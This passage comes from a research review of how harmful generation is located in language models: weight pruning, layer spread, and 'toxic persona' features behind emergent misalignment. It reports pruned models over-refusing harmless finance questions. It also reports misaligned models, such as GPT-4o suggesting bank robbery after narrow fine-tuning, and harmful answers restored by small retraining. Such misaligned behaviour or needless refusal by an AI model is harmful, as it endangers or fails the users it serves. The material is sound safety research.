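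The controls are much stronger than those for the Gemma feature groups, and they show that the choice of weights matters. Orgad and colleagues pruned random weights, matched to the top-ranked ones in number and size in every part of the model, and saw essentially no change in harmfulness or general ability. Pruning the next-highest-ranked weights reduced harmfulness, but by less than pruning the top ones.

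### Shared weights and the cost of removing them

Orgad and colleagues tested whether the same weights produce different kinds of harmful text. They pruned weights selected from answers about one kind of harm and tested the model on another, excluding requests that involved both. Pruning the weights selected from malware answers also reduced hate speech, sexual content and instructions for physical harm, and the other combinations gave similar results. The sets of weights for different harms overlapped with each other much more than with a set selected from answers to trivia questions.

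This is good evidence that the harms share weights, but the weights may not be specific to harm. All the answers used for selection came from models with their refusals removed, replying to requests from the same collection. The shared weights might help a model comply with any request on a topic it has learned to treat as sensitive.

An experiment on financial advice fits this explanation. After pruning, Llama refused 70.1% of harmless questions about finance, up from 2.3%. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen still answered nearly all of them, but it began 73% of its replies with an apology, which it had never done before pruning. One could test this further by selecting weights using answers to harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as the one about killing a Python process. If pruning those weights reduced harmful answers just as much, "harmful generation" would be too narrow a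 description of what those weights do.

General abilities declined only slightly. Trivia accuracy fell from 68% to 64% in Llama and from 69% to 65% in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen. Average accuracy on a set of reasoning tests fell by four or five points. When Orgad and colleagues selected weights for factual knowledge in the same way, pruning them reduced trivia accuracy and harmfulness together, so the method can't isolate every ability.

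### Producing harm and recognising it

The pruned models could still recognise harmful requests. The table shows results before and after pruning. The first row gives the grader's harmfulness score, and the last gives another model's rating of explanations.

| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B, before | After | Qwen2.5-14B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers (0–1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
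| Harmful requests classified correctly | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Harmless requests classified correctly | 98% | 68% | 100% | 88% |
| Quality of explanations of harm (1–5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |

Orgad and colleagues had to supply the opening of each reply to get these results. Without one, the pruned models refused nearly every request to explain why something was harmful, and Qwen also refused 91% of the classification questions. Pruning noticeably weakened recognition too, since the pruned Llama classified about a third of harmless requests as harmful. But both models lost far more of their ability to produce harmful text than to recognise it.

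Training the pruned models on 30 harmful examples partly restored their harmful answers, so much of the underlying knowledge must have survived. Some of the restored answers had the right format but little useful content. A pruned Llama asked to design a tool for writing fake reviews gave only a name and a one-sentence description.

Beyond the evidence that harmfulness and refusal have different directions, these results suggest that a model has weights for writing harmful text that it hardly needs for recognising harm. A token-based search tends to find recognition features, which may have little connection to those weights.

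### Few weights, many layers

A small set of weights can be spread across many layers. Orgad and colleagues looked for the shortest range of consecutive layers in which pruning had about the same effect as pruning the whole model. For the weights that support refusal, five to seven layers were enough in each of three models. For the weights that produce harmful answers, Llama needed 16 of its 32 layers, and in both Qwen models even ranges covering half the layers were not enough.

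Llama's 16 layers were layers 2 to 17, counting from zero. Pruning the selected weights in only the second half of the model did not change its score of 0.67. This is surprising given the late MLP effects in Ganguli and Moraffah and the late steering effects in Das and colleagues. The findings are compatible, because steering may work best where the output is easiest to change, but the pruning result is another reason not to treat the late layers as the source of the harm.

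Gemma-2-2B may also be the wrong kind of model to search, since a small base model could well lack the compact set of weights for harmful generation found in larger, safety-trained ones. In the smallest Qwen model tested, with 1.5 billion parameters, Orgad and colleagues could not separate harmful generation from general ability. Safety training also seems to increase the separation. When they allowed trivia accuracy to fall by at most five percentage points and attacked the models by supplying an opening, pruning reduced harmfulness by 92% in the instruction-tuned Llama but only 48% in its base version. One exception was the 14-billion-parameter Qwen base model, which often refused before pruning and showed a 93.5% reduction.

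The small number of weights can be consistent with the finding that reproducing the effect of DPO training on toxicity takes about half of a model's MLP neurons. Pruning looks for weights whose removal breaks the behaviour, and removing a few essential parts can stop a process that depends on many others.

### Features that appear after harmful training

Pruning these weights did not reliably prevent another failure, *emergent misalignment*, in which further training on bad answers in one narrow area makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. For example, after OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4o on incorrect car maintenance advice, it suggested bank robbery to someone who needed money quickly. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) searched for the cause by comparing the model before and after such training.

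Wang and colleagues used an SAE with 2.1 million features at the model's middle layer and measured how much each feature's average activation rose on 44 test questions. They steered the original model with 1,000 of the features that rose most, then kept the 10 that produced the most misaligned answers without making more than 10% of the output incoherent. Adding the strongest feature's direction made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models largely suppressed their misalignment. They call this a "toxic persona" feature because it is most active on text by morally questionable characters. Choosing and testing the features on the same questions probably exaggerates their effects somewhat, but the steering worked in both directions and on models trained in several areas.

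A search that started from harmful words might never have found these features, because many of them track a property of a long passage, such as sarcasm, and the tokens that activate them "do not obviously relate to the concept they represent". Some of the test questions, such as "hey I feel bored", contain no harmful words.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results in four open models. Steering single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time and brought the rate in misaligned models back to nearly normal.

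Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found related directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful training. The model processed the same response twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Because the response was identical, its words could not explain differences in the vectors at its tokens. Removing these directions throughout harmful training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

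Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so it may have had nothing to generalise. Orgad and colleagues avoided this problem when they pruned a different set of weights, selected using narrowly misaligned answers. Their pruned models still learned to give the bad advice, but gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions much less often.

### The methods side by side

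The table includes two studies from earlier sections, one on words readable behind refusals and one on toxic neurons. Some of the disagreement about location arises because the studies cover different behaviours, from toxic language to emergent misalignment. The methods also differ in whether they read, add, replace or remove something.

| Method | Starting point | Models | Where it locates harm | Kind of evidence |
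|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept-aligned tokens (Das and colleagues) | Negative words in an unsafe answer | Gemma-2-2B; a small test on Gemma-2-9B-IT | Groups of three SAE features, mostly in layers 14–25 of 26 | Amplification, without a random-feature control |
| Jacobian lens (*DANGERLENS*) | Refusals by models with different training histories | Qwen1.5, 0.5B to 7B | Dangerous words in readouts from middle and late layers | Observation |
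| Toxic neurons (*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*) | Neurons' contributions to a toxicity direction | GPT-2 Medium, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B, Mistral-7B | About half of the MLP neurons in Gemma-2-2B | Patching, scored on generated text |
| Causal mediation (Ganguli and Moraffah) | Paired harmful and harmless prompts | Six Qwen and Llama models, 1B to 7B | Late MLP blocks and the end of the prompt | Patching, scored on the next token |
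| Weight pruning (Orgad and colleagues) | Harmful answers | Mainly Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5, 14B and 32B | About 0.0005% of weights, spread over many layers | Removal, with random and next-ranked controls |
| Comparison before and after training (Wang and colleagues) | Change in behaviour after narrow training | GPT-4o | Ten SAE features in the middle layer | Steering in both directions |
| Persona directions (Nadaf) | One response attributed to two kinds of speaker | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | A few shared directions, tested in layers 18, 24 and 30 of 48 | Removal during training and addition afterwards, with random controls |
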